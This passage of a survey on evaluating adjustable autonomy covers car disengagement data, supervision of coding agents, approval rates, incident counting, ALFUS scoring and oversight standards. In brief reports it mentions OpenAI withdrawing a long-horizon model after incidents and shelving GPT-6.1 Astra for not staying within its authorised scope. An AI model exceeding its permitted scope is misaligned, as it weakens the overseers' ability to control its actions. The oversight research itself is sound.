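Several of the users, including all three authors, had helped to build the system, so they knew better than most people what to expect of it. The wider project also produced the Travel Elves, which monitored people's trips and eventually went into use at DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) reports that things there "did not go exactly as planned". The Travel Elves were a different application, so the comparison is loose, but success among the developers' own colleagues is not enough to show that a system will work for other users.

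### What a disengagement counts

The best-known field record of people taking control from machines comes from California, where manufacturers have had to report *disengagements* of automated test cars every year since 2014. A disengagement occurs when the safety driver takes over because of a technology failure or some other concern. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) describes three types. The car initiates an automated disengagement, the driver initiates a manual one, and a planned one is part of a fault injection campaign.

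A single count of the times a driver took over from the car mixes up several of the criteria. The count rises by one whether the car recognises its limits and hands over in good time or heads for a lamp post until the driver grabs the wheel. The reports for 2015 to 2017 also gave drivers' reaction times, measured from the car's alert until the driver had manual control. These times measure controllability in the field, but they leave out every case in which the car gave no alert.

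The usual summary is miles per disengagement, which depends heavily on where the cars drive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that controlled-access highways probably produce fewer disengagements than crowded city streets. Here is an invented comparison of two companies that each drive 200,000 miles:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 180,000 | 20,000 |
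| Highway miles per disengagement | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| City miles | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| City miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total disengagements | 38 | 91 |
| Miles per disengagement overall | 5,263 | 2,198 |

Company B's cars do twice as well as Company A's on both kinds of road, but Company B's overall figure is less than half of Company A's because it tests mostly in the city.

A car's disengagement rate depends on the safety driver as much as on the road. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors in 100,000 miles. A cautious driver corrects all ten and takes over another 30 times unnecessarily, for a total of 40 disengagements. A reluctant driver corrects only six, and the other four happen not to cause a crash. Judged by disengagements, the same car looks more than six times as good with the second driver. Companies that want a low rate therefore have a reason to discourage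 their drivers from intervening, even though safety drivers are there to intervene.

Some evidence suggests that drivers' attitudes affect real-world disengagement figures. Studies reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that automated disengagements declined as cars gained experience, while the rate of manual ones stayed high. The researchers attribute this to a lack of trust. Automated and manual disengagements also rise and fall together from month to month, but this is weaker evidence about trust than it may seem, because both would rise in any month when the cars drove more miles.

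People still treat disengagement figures as conclusive. In a statement against Uber's plans for robotaxis, the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that the cars of Uber's partner Nuro fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The software may have become worse, but Nuro could also have moved to harder routes, tested a new component or told its drivers to be more careful. The two averages don't show which of these happened. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for the sixth year in a row. With no miles there can be no disengagements, so Tesla's lack of them is no evidence of how well its system drives.

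### From disengagements to accidents

Some researchers try to estimate accident rates from disengagement rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the California data one of the most reliable public sources on how these systems develop over time. It combines Waymo's rate of one disengagement per 60,000 miles with an estimate that 2 to 8 percent of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. This gives one potential accident every 750,000 to 3 million miles, compared with about one every 476,000 miles for human drivers.

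The division is correct, but the percentage applies only to critical disengagements, while the rate apparently covers all of them. This makes the car look more dangerous than it is. The calculation also ignores dangerous situations in which the driver never took over, which makes the car look safer than it is. Nobody knows which error is larger. The percentage is also based on simulations that Waymo ran itself.

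Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use statistical models to predict future disengagements per mile. They consider these predictions valuable for planning a test programme but unsuitable for safety claims. Disengagements may fall because engineers have fixed the common, minor faults, while the rare faults that kill people remain.

Their alternative is to combine crash records with what engineers already have good reason to believe before the road tests. Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the crash rate per mile is at most some very low target $\epsilon$. The assessor wants to show that the rate is below a less demanding limit $p$. After $n$ miles without a crash, the most pessimistic conclusion that is still consistent with this prior knowledge is

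$$\Pr(\text{rate}\le p)=\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The formula assumes that if the car misses the target, its crash rate is only just above the limit, where the excess is hardest to detect from a long run without crashes. Suppose the limit is one crash per million miles and the target is one per 100 million. With 90 percent prior confidence that the car meets the target, about 755,000 miles without a crash are enough for 95 percent confidence that it is within the limit. The usual calculation, which uses no prior knowledge, requires about 3 million. With only 50 percent prior confidence, the requirement rises to 2.97 million miles, which removes nearly all of the advantage.

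So a field record is much more useful for checking a car that engineers already have strong reasons to trust than for replacing those reasons. The simple version of the method also assumes a constant crash rate, although companies update their software during tests. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to cases where the car or its surroundings change.

### California drops the measure

The California DMV notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the state's reports on autonomous vehicle testing "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports exclude simulations and tests on private roads or in other states. They also exclude vehicles operating under deployment permits, so they cover a company's experiments but not its mature service.

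In April 2026, the California DMV announced new rules that replace disengagement reporting, though some provisions take effect later than others (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary interventions. Companies will now report miles travelled, crashes, system failures after which a test driver took over, and driverless vehicles that become immobilised. They must also report hard braking during tests on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking means losing at least 3 metres per second of speed while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

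The new reports are a clear improvement for measuring safety and survivability. A sensor can record hard braking regardless of what the driver thinks of the car, and immobilisations are a good sign of how often a vehicle responds to trouble by stopping. But sharp braking for a child on a 25 mph street won't be recorded as hard braking. Someone employed by the manufacturer also has to decide whether a driver took over because of a system failure or out of caution. Stakeholders asked for the narrower category to avoid the burden of reporting routine events. The precautionary takeovers were poor evidence about safety, but they contained some information about how far trained drivers trusted the cars, which the new reports will leave out.

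Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, see this as a general problem with data that companies collect for monitoring or to satisfy a regulator. They argue that two systems should be compared only if the recorded event represents the quality being judged, the systems had comparable opportunities to fail, the conditions matched, and events were recorded in the same way. US federal crash reports are useful for noticing incidents but fail several of these tests, because they lack the miles driven needed to calculate a crash rate, companies differ in what they can find out about a crash, and a single crash may produce several reports.

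Lin and colleagues see more promise in studies that include mileage, such as one comparing 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with human benchmarks. But even large fleets gather evidence about severe accidents slowly, because it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in them. All the permit holders in California together drove a little over 9 million test miles in the latest reporting year.

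### How people supervise a coding agent

Users of coding agents can often choose how much to supervise. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for approval before each action by default, but users can have all actions approved automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on data from millions of interactions to examine how people use these settings.

| | Less experienced users | More experienced users |
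|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts. Experienced users interrupt more often than new users, even though they trust the agent enough to stop approving each action. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how they supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

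The change of method probably doesn't explain the whole increase. For it to do so, users would have to interrupt about 1 percent of turns in sessions with manual approval and 21 percent in the others, assuming both kinds of session have the same number of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so closer monitoring or harder tasks probably contribute. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the interruption rate for each setting.

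The comparison by experience also doesn't show how typical users change over time. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was a very heavy user, averaging about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent had presumably left long before, which alone would raise the average rate of automatic approval. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as trust building steadily, but following the same people from their first session to their 750th would be a better test.

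Users sometimes interrupt an agent that hasn't made a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7 percent, users had received enough help to continue alone. A count of interruptions therefore overstates how often people correct the agent. Controllability requires the agent to stop quickly when people correct it, which the count doesn't measure.

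Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), while only 11 percent of stops are requests for approval before an action. Asking more questions on harder tasks is desirable, but Anthropic acknowledges that the questions may not come at the right moments. Finding out would require checking how often things went wrong when Claude didn't ask.

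Turn length is another measure of autonomy. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and then fell somewhat. Turn length resembles neglect time but doesn't account for performance, so a 45-minute turn may include 40 minutes of useless work. Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures are more informative because they cover both results and supervision. They don't show that less supervision caused better results, since the product and the way staff used it may have improved over the same months.

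### Beyond one product

Anthropic also analysed 998,481 individual actions by agents that other companies run on its models. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Overall, 73 percent of actions seemed to have a human in the loop. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8 percent, seemed irreversible, although some of these may have taken place in simulations. These figures are rough. Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the real share of actions with human involvement is probably lower.

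All of this evidence comes from a single developer, and agents built on other models may behave differently. Other researchers have found broadly similar results using other methods. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, in which experienced developers were more likely to accept agent-written code, and a survey by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in commercial use tend to be simple and supervised by humans. Neither measures interruptions, so it is unclear whether the rise from 5 to 9 percent would appear with another company's agent.

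Anthropic concludes from its results that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The data show that experienced users often abandon step-by-step approval when they can. But the argument depends on how many harmful actions got through under each setting, which the data don't include.

### What a high approval rate can mean

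Users who keep the permission prompts nearly always agree to them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an approval rate of 93 percent for Claude Code. This could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible. It could equally mean that people click "yes" without reading. Two invented cases with 1,000 proposals each have exactly this rate:

| | Good agent, attentive user | Poor agent, inattentive user |
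|---|---|---|
| Harmful or mistaken proposals | 10 | 200 |
| Of these, refused | 10 | 70 |
| Sound proposals refused as a matter of taste | 60 | 0 |
| Harmful or mistaken proposals approved | 0 | 130 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The quickest way to tell the cases apart is to have an independent expert review a random sample of the *approved* actions. A sample of 50 would contain about seven bad actions in the second case, where 14 percent of approved actions are bad, and none in the first. This check takes little work, and a company could repeat it every month.

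A review like this measures the result of supervision but reveals little about the user's attention when the agent is good. To measure attention, a company could add a few harmless but clearly wrong proposals, with the users' consent, and count how many they refuse. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way. The time people take to approve is also useful, since nobody can read a 300-line change in one second, though a slow answer may only mean that the user was away. Reporting approvals by severity helps too, because someone who approves every request to read a file without checking but studies every request to delete one is supervising sensibly, and will still have a very high approval rate.

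The developer Simon Willison argued in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't lead to safe behaviour, because they tire of it. He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, which spares users most of the prompts and tries to block dangerous actions itself. He also notes that auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11 percent of the cases under discussion. That is better than a tired user only if the user would have approved more than 11 percent of the same actions. The 93 percent figure doesn't measure this, because it covers all proposals, most of which were presumably harmless.

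### Two withdrawals in 2026

Companies sometimes adjust a machine's autonomy across the whole organisation by withdrawing it from use or limiting access to it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI withdrew a model designed for long tasks from internal use after incidents, and later restored limited access with added monitoring.

The episode is partly encouraging about controllability, because the people in charge could stop the model and enable it again, which are two of the four powers. But withdrawing a model from everyone is a very blunt way to stop it, and they did so only after the incidents. This doesn't show whether anyone could have halted a particular action in time. To show that, an incident report would need to include the same delays and counts of actions as a test of a stop button. On safety, the incidents show that the earlier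 precautions were insufficient for this model. Judging whether the new monitoring is sufficient will require evidence from use under it.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company used its power to *prevent* before the public had access, which is much better than withdrawing the model afterwards. The test result is evidence of poor restraint in the model itself, but it does not show that GPT-6.1 Astra is less safe than models other companies have released, because a company that never tests whether its agents stay within their authorised scope would have no such result to act on. Comparing models would require the rate of violations on the same tasks, with the same permissions and the same outside checks.

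### Incidents nobody noticed

Better monitoring can make a system look worse because staff notice more of its incidents. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 incidents in a month and its staff notice 30 percent of them. The company then improves both the agents and the monitoring, so that only 10 incidents happen in a month and staff notice 90 percent. The official count rises from six to nine, although the real number has halved. Comparisons of incident counts between companies or between years have the same problem.

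It is possible to estimate how many incidents went unnoticed if two separate methods look for them. Say that users report 20 incidents, an automatic monitor flags 30, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the users' 20, or 60 percent. If it catches 60 percent of all incidents, its 30 must come from a total of 50:

$$\frac{20\times30}{12}=50$$

The two lists together contain 38 different incidents out of an estimated 50, so about 12 went unnoticed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. The estimate is reliable only if users and the monitor detect incidents independently. Incidents that are easy for users to spot are probably easy for the monitor too, in which case the true total is higher than 50. Both may miss an agent that quietly copies a file to the wrong place.

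The lack of a control group is easier to fix. When a company introduces a new permission setting, it could switch it on for a random half of new users and compare how much work each half finishes, how often people intervene and how many harmful actions an independent reviewer finds. Software companies routinely run such trials on much less important features. The company would still be evaluating its own system. Lin and colleagues accept that this may be necessary, because operators often have the only complete records of when and how their systems ran, but they want operators to disclose their definitions and methods and let outsiders repeat the analysis where possible. For coding agents, that would mean giving outside researchers a random sample of sessions, including ones in which nobody reported a problem.

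## Reviews, scoring schemes and standards

Outside researchers can repeat a company's analysis of its own system only if both count the same things in the same way. For more than twenty years, experts have tried to agree on what to count by using literature reviews, scoring schemes, technical standards and, more recently, law.

### Reviews of the research

In *Adjustable autonomy*, Mostafa, Ahmad and Mustapha (2019) reviewed 171 papers and examined 78 in detail. They compared approaches, set out what a system needs in order to adjust its autonomy, and looked at assessment techniques and research gaps. The works they cite use varied measurements. In one, a robot measures its own confidence to decide when to switch modes. Another compares how well two models of adjustable autonomy work as one person takes on more robots. Others try to measure how much autonomy an agent has, which isn't a measure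 of quality, since a machine can have a lot of autonomy and use it badly. The newest works in the bibliography date from 2015, so the review is of little help with agents built on language models.

Two years earlier, members of the same group had tested their own design on a drone. In *Formulating layered adjustable autonomy for unmanned aerial vehicles*, Mostafa, Ahmad and colleagues (2017) list the drawbacks of adjustable autonomy as constraining the agents, adding to people's workload and exposing the system to disturbances. They assess an agent when it selects a task, selects its actions and carries them out, so that a more competent agent can replace it at any of these points. The drawbacks they list mostly concern task performance and survivability, not whether people can predict or stop the drone.

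The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has also published a review of adaptive automation. Its findings are more positive than the mixed results reported by Saghafian and colleagues. In general, adaptive automation improved task performance and helped operators understand what the automation was doing. The little research on automation failures found that it also helped operators notice them and recover.

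### Scoring unmanned systems with ALFUS

The most ambitious scoring scheme is probably ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored a working group that held 17 workshops on it between 2003 and 2007. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes the result. The group began with levels of autonomy but changed its central concept to "contextual autonomous capability", which has three axes, each running from 0 to 10: the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and independence from humans.

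| Score | Mission | Environment | Independence from humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle, limited replanning | Dynamic but simple | Person approves decisions and interacts 36–65% of the time |
| 7 | Team missions, much planning in real time | Highly dynamic, with adversaries | Person sets strategic goals and interacts 6–35% of the time |
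| 10 | Missions for teams of teams, all planning in real time | Least margin for error, most uncertainty | Almost no interaction |

The working group used three axes because independence alone can be trivial. A washing machine runs a wash cycle without human help, but the group didn't think this justified rating it as highly autonomous.

To score a machine, evaluators break its mission into smaller and smaller tasks, rate the smallest ones on each metric, and combine the ratings into scores for larger tasks and finally for the mission. The metrics for human independence include the share of mission time in which people intervene, the share of the plan they make in advance, and their workload. The group proposed measuring the environment's complexity by dividing the number of choices open to the machine by the number of correct ones. In a flat, empty field every move is correct, so the complexity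 is 1. At a junction where only one of four routes leads anywhere useful, it is 4. The group recognised that this ratio isn't enough, because a railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1 although the tunnel is much harder to get through.

The arithmetic for combining the scores was also unfinished. In an example from the group's software tool, a task scores 6 on one metric and 8 on another, with weights of 1 and 1.2. The tool gives

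$$\frac{6\times1+8\times1.2}{2}=7.8$$

A weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and come to 7.1. With the tool's method, a task that scores 10 on both metrics gets 11 on a scale that ends at 10. Huang and colleagues have not settled what the weights should add up to, and recommend using only weights of 0 and 1 for now.

Average scores can be misleading. Huang and colleagues point out that a machine with poor perception can't carry out complex behaviour, however well it plans, so in such cases the lower score should be used instead. They also consider it an oversimplification to combine the mission, environment and independence axes into a single index. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 have the same total as 2, 5 and 8, although the second machine does much simpler work with much less help.

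Suppose a job requires scores of 6, 4 and 5, and a robot has 6, 7 and 3. The robot's total of 16 exceeds the required 15, but its third score, for independence, is too low, so the robot will fail if the job is in a cellar without radio reception. Comparing the scores axis by axis reveals this shortfall and is probably the best use of ALFUS. The working group suggested that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the machine has.

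A high score still doesn't mean that the machine works well. For example, people might spend 4 percent of the mission time on one medicine delivery robot and 20 percent on another in the same hospital, so the first would score higher for independence. But the first might take one package in ten to the wrong ward because it never asks when a label is unclear, while the second asks and gets only one in a hundred wrong. ALFUS assumes that the mission's goals already specify the required performance. Huang and colleagues discuss making performance a fourth axis, but they don't settle this or where safety belongs.

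More independence can make a system worse on other criteria. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation leaves its operators less able to take over. Bainbridge raised a very similar problem. *From Here to Autonomy* presents a model of human oversight that brings together decades of research on this problem. If the conundrum holds for a given machine, an upgrade that raises its independence score may reduce its controllability.

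ALFUS is also awkward to apply to *adjustable* autonomy. Its scores normally describe a machine in general, and the working group hadn't decided how to treat scores that change during a mission. Suppose a drone spends half its flight time at level 8 over open country and half at level 2 near people. Its average is 5, though it never flies at that level, and the average is the same whether it changes levels smoothly or abruptly hands control to an unprepared pilot.

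### Common metrics for people and robots

*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) aims to give researchers a toolkit of measures to choose from rather than a scale. It proposes measures for five kinds of task (navigation, perception, management, manipulation and social interaction) and common measures for the system, its operator and the robot.

One measure, *level of autonomy discrepancies*, comes very close to testing adjustment itself. It compares the level of autonomy that a situation calls for with the level that the person and robot actually use. An experimenter might set up an obstacle that the robot can't identify without help, then check whether control passes to the person. The test needs some situations that call for help and some that don't. If ten out of 20 call for help, a robot that always hands over control is right in only those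 ten. Somebody also has to know the best level in advance, which is easy for a staged obstacle and much harder for a real rescue.

Steinfeld and colleagues also propose measuring *intervention response time*. They divide it into steps much like those a supervisor goes through to stop a robot, starting with the delivery of the robot's request. It can be measured from when the robot asks for help or from when the operator recognises the problem. If an operator notices that a robot is stuck 20 seconds after it asks for help and frees it 5 seconds later, the response time is 25 seconds by the first definition and 5 by the second.

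Schemes also define effectiveness differently. Steinfeld and colleagues define it as the share of a mission that the system accomplishes with the autonomy its designers intended. If a robot is supposed to work alone and a person has to intervene 20 percent of the time, it is 80 percent effective. Bradshaw's group compares what the machine does with what people want. The same robot could be fully effective in Bradshaw's sense if the operator wants to make the decisions at those points herself. Anyone comparing effectiveness scores from two papers needs to check which definition each one uses.

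The toolkit also covers the robot, including how well it monitors itself and recovers from faults, but the measure it proposes for this is qualitative. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022), including Steinfeld and Goodrich, later developed metrics for robots that assess their own proficiency before, during or after a task. These metrics matter for adjustable autonomy because a robot that overestimates its ability will ask for help too late.

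### Choosing among the metrics

A long list of metrics creates a problem of its own. If a researcher tests 20 independent measures at the usual 5 percent level, and the two systems don't really differ on any of them, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

Donmez, Pina and Cummings, in *Evaluation Criteria for Human-Automation Performance Metrics* (2008), therefore offer criteria for choosing a small set:

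- **Experimental constraints:** whether the researchers can afford the measurement, and whether it suits the test environment.
- **Comprehensive understanding:** how much it explains that the other metrics don't.
- **Construct validity:** whether it captures the quality it is supposed to capture.
- **Statistical efficiency:** whether it can show a real difference with the available participants.
- **Measurement technique efficiency:** whether taking the measurement disturbs the people or the task.

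The second criterion explains why measuring mission success isn't enough. People often compensate for bad design, so a team may finish every mission because its operators have learned to work around a confusing display. Measuring what the operators do would reveal this, whereas a second measure of mission success would add very little.

Construct validity is often the hardest kind of validity to achieve. For example, some researchers have measured workload by how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes when people sweat. But people also sweat under stress, so a change in conductance isn't enough on its own to show that the workload has changed.

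The criteria can conflict. For example, researchers can find out what operators know about a situation by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking questions. The answers are more objective than a self-rating, but the interruption may affect how the operators perform afterwards. Donmez and colleagues therefore recommend judging a set of metrics as a whole. They don't believe any one set is best for every application, which is a good reason for evaluators to treat the seven criteria as a checklist and pick the ones that matter for their machine. They leave weighing a metric's drawbacks against its benefits to later work.

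### Workload and trust questionnaires

Task performance includes cognitive costs, which researchers usually estimate by asking people. In the best-known questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), participants rate a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Researchers often combine the six ratings into one number from 0 to 100. An operator who gives 40 on every scale has the same average as one who gives 30 on five scales and 90 for frustration, although the second is much more likely to switch the automation off.

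Self-ratings are inexpensive and don't disturb the task, but people interpret them differently. Donmez and colleagues note that some people report their peak workload and others their average. Self-ratings of situation awareness are less reliable still, because people may not realise what they have missed. In an experiment by Vidulich and Hughes that Donmez and colleagues describe, about half of the participants rated their awareness by how much information they had attended to, and the other half by how much they thought they had overlooked.

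Trust questionnaires measure an attitude. Steinfeld and colleagues recommend measuring trust because it probably affects how far people rely on an imperfect machine. Trustworthiness depends on what the machine does, so the two can change independently. A friendlier voice, for example, could raise trust without preventing any errors. Safety ratings also measure people's impressions, and Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2008) accordingly call what they measure *perceived* safety in *Measuring the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety of robots*.

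A U.S. Air Force report lists problems of automation, including the difficulty of developing trust that matches how reliable a system is in different circumstances. This match matters more than the amount of trust. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and two supervisors each decide which to accept.

| | Supervisor with more trust | Supervisor with less trust |
|---|---|---|
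| Right recommendations accepted | 88 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct decisions in total | 91 | 94 |

On a questionnaire, the first supervisor would rate the machine higher, but the second makes better use of it. Evaluators should therefore record what people accept and refuse as well as how they feel. Questionnaires still help explain the record, for example by showing that people refuse good advice because of one bad experience.

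### The dispute over levels of autonomy

Many scoring schemes go back to a list that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Its ten levels range from the person doing everything to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan's later explanation that he never intended the levels as "a prescription for designing automation". Sheridan also criticised the US road safety agency's levels for automated vehicles as unsuited to their context.

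Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They argue that adjustable autonomy, adaptive automation and several related approaches use levels of autonomy to benchmark a machine's performance and to divide up the work. They want designers to start instead from *interdependence*, the ways each party's work depends on the other's. When two people carry a sofa downstairs, for example, the person at the bottom needs to know when the other is about to turn, and it makes little sense to ask how autonomous each of them is. Since Bradshaw's group also wrote the list of seven criteria, the objection is partly a criticism of its own earlier approach.

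In the group's method, *coactive design*, designers go through a job step by step and ask who can do each step, who could help, and what the parties need to observe, predict and direct in each other. In the block-collecting game at Delft, for example, either player could fetch a block alone, so a scheme based on levels would give the agent as much of the fetching as possible. Designers who analysed interdependence would also see that each player needs to know which room and colour the other has chosen. The game illustrates the objection well but is a weak test of it, because the experimenters deliberately left out such coordination.

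Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends levels of automation as part of a model of trade-offs. He was responding to David Kaber, whose article on the assumptions behind such frameworks opened a special issue of a human factors journal, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Wickens argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of Kaber's concerns about its usefulness in design. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments partly supports him. Ranking systems by degree of automation predicted the direction of the change in routine performance, even though the ranking leaves out nearly everything about how people and machines coordinate.

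Jamieson and Skraaning, in their response to Kaber, welcome models that include teamwork and trust but think the debate lacks data. Researchers recognised in 1951 that dividing work between people and machines would require measuring how well each does it. In 1985, a reviewer still complained that the methods assumed such data would exist. The lack of data is a problem for both sides of the debate. An analysis of interdependence can reveal that two players need to see each other's plans, but only an experiment can show how many collisions a display of those plans would prevent.

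Interdependence is also laborious to assess. A team of five people and machines has ten pairs, so a job with 30 steps has up to 300 relationships to check. The result doesn't fit on a label and would be hard to use for comparing two products. Diagrams can make the result more manageable. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe one kind, called Team Design Patterns, which show the roles, responsibilities and coordination in a team of people and machines.

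### Five roles for the user of an AI agent

The levels that Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed for AI agents in 2025 are a good test of both positions because they describe the user's role instead of the machine's power. At the first level, the user is an *operator* who directs the agent throughout. At the second, the user is a *collaborator* who plans and works alongside it. At the third, a *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent takes the lead. At the fourth, an *approver* steps in only for risky or specified actions. At the fifth, an *observer* can only monitor the agent and stop it in an emergency.

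These levels partly meet the objection, since a role is a relationship between two parties. Unlike an analysis of interdependence, they also provide short names that a company can use in a rule, such as "no agent may make payments with the user as a mere observer". Wickens's case for levels seems strongest here. A tester could also run the same tasks at two levels to see which produces more errors.

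The objection still applies to an agent that does several kinds of work. Someone may plan a holiday with an agent as a collaborator, then let it book the hotel with only a final approval. Averaging the two levels would give "consultant", a role the user never had. Two agents at the approver level can also behave very differently if one asks before every payment and the other asks before deleting a file. A user who wants to check payments would find the first agent far more effective. Rating each kind of action separately would solve much of this, though the result would start to resemble the step-by-step table that Johnson and colleagues recommend.

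The level also doesn't show how well a user can perform the role. An observer may have a clear display and a stop button that works within a second, or a log file and a stop button that does nothing until the current task ends. Levels are useful for naming the settings a test compares, but controllability and predictability need their own measurements at each setting.

### What the ISO standards define

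Two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, publish joint standards for AI. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model, which means an organised list of characteristics that an evaluator should consider. It extends a general model of software quality, and several of its additions resemble the seven criteria:

- **User controllability** is how far a user can intervene appropriately and in time.
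- **Intervenability** is how far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm.
- **Robustness** is how far the system keeps working correctly in any circumstances.
- **Functional adaptability** is how well the system acquires information from data or its own past actions and uses it in future predictions.

The first three fit fairly well with controllability, safety and survivability. Functional adaptability differs from adaptability in Bradshaw's sense because it requires learning. A robot that slows down whenever its floor sensor detects water responds to its context without learning anything. A film service that learns what a customer likes has functional adaptability, but may still recommend horror films when the customer's child borrows the account.

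ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), a technical specification and so a step below a full international standard, deals only with controllability. It covers the system states that people need to be able to observe, the changes between those states, the process and cost of transferring control, uncertainty during a transfer, and ways of checking all this. The attention to transfer is welcome because someone can be formally in control without having effective control, like a driver who has only just touched the wheel.

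Neither document sets a general pass mark. This makes sense because the standards cover very different products, and five seconds is a reasonable time to stop a translation program but far too long for a circular saw. However, a company can follow both standards and still choose a limit that suits its product. ISO 26262 at least ties its controllability classes for cars to stricter or looser design requirements.

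### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these qualities legal requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, which matters for machines that are dangerous to switch off abruptly.

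Article 14 also requires providers to make overseers aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness may not help much if overseers have no time to check. Suppose a recruiter has an hour to review the ranking of 500 applicants. She knows about automation bias and has the authority to overrule the system, but she has only seven seconds per applicant. The design could satisfy every item in the article and the oversight could still achieve very little. A test with some deliberately wrong rankings would show how many she catches.

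Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backups and fail-safe plans are among the ways to achieve this. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The article itself sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't specify how many faults a system must survive.

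The oversight rules set one numerical requirement. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently overlooks 10 percent of false matches, only 1 percent get past both. If the second person mostly trusts the first, the figure will be closer to 10 percent, so the rule's value depends on how independent the two checks are.

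The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Those standards could supply some of the missing test methods and limits.

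Even then, Articles 14 and 15 won't apply directly to many of the machines discussed so far. Cars and aircraft have their own EU legislation, and an agent that edits code or buys office supplies isn't normally high-risk. Developers of these systems can still use the articles as a list of questions.

### Which criteria each scheme covers

The table counts a criterion as covered if the scheme addresses it directly, and marks looser matches as partial.

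| Scheme | Criteria covered | Number or threshold | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFUS (Huang and colleagues) | Adaptability and task performance, both in part | 0–10 on each axis; no pass mark | Whether the machine does its work well, and whether people can predict or stop it |
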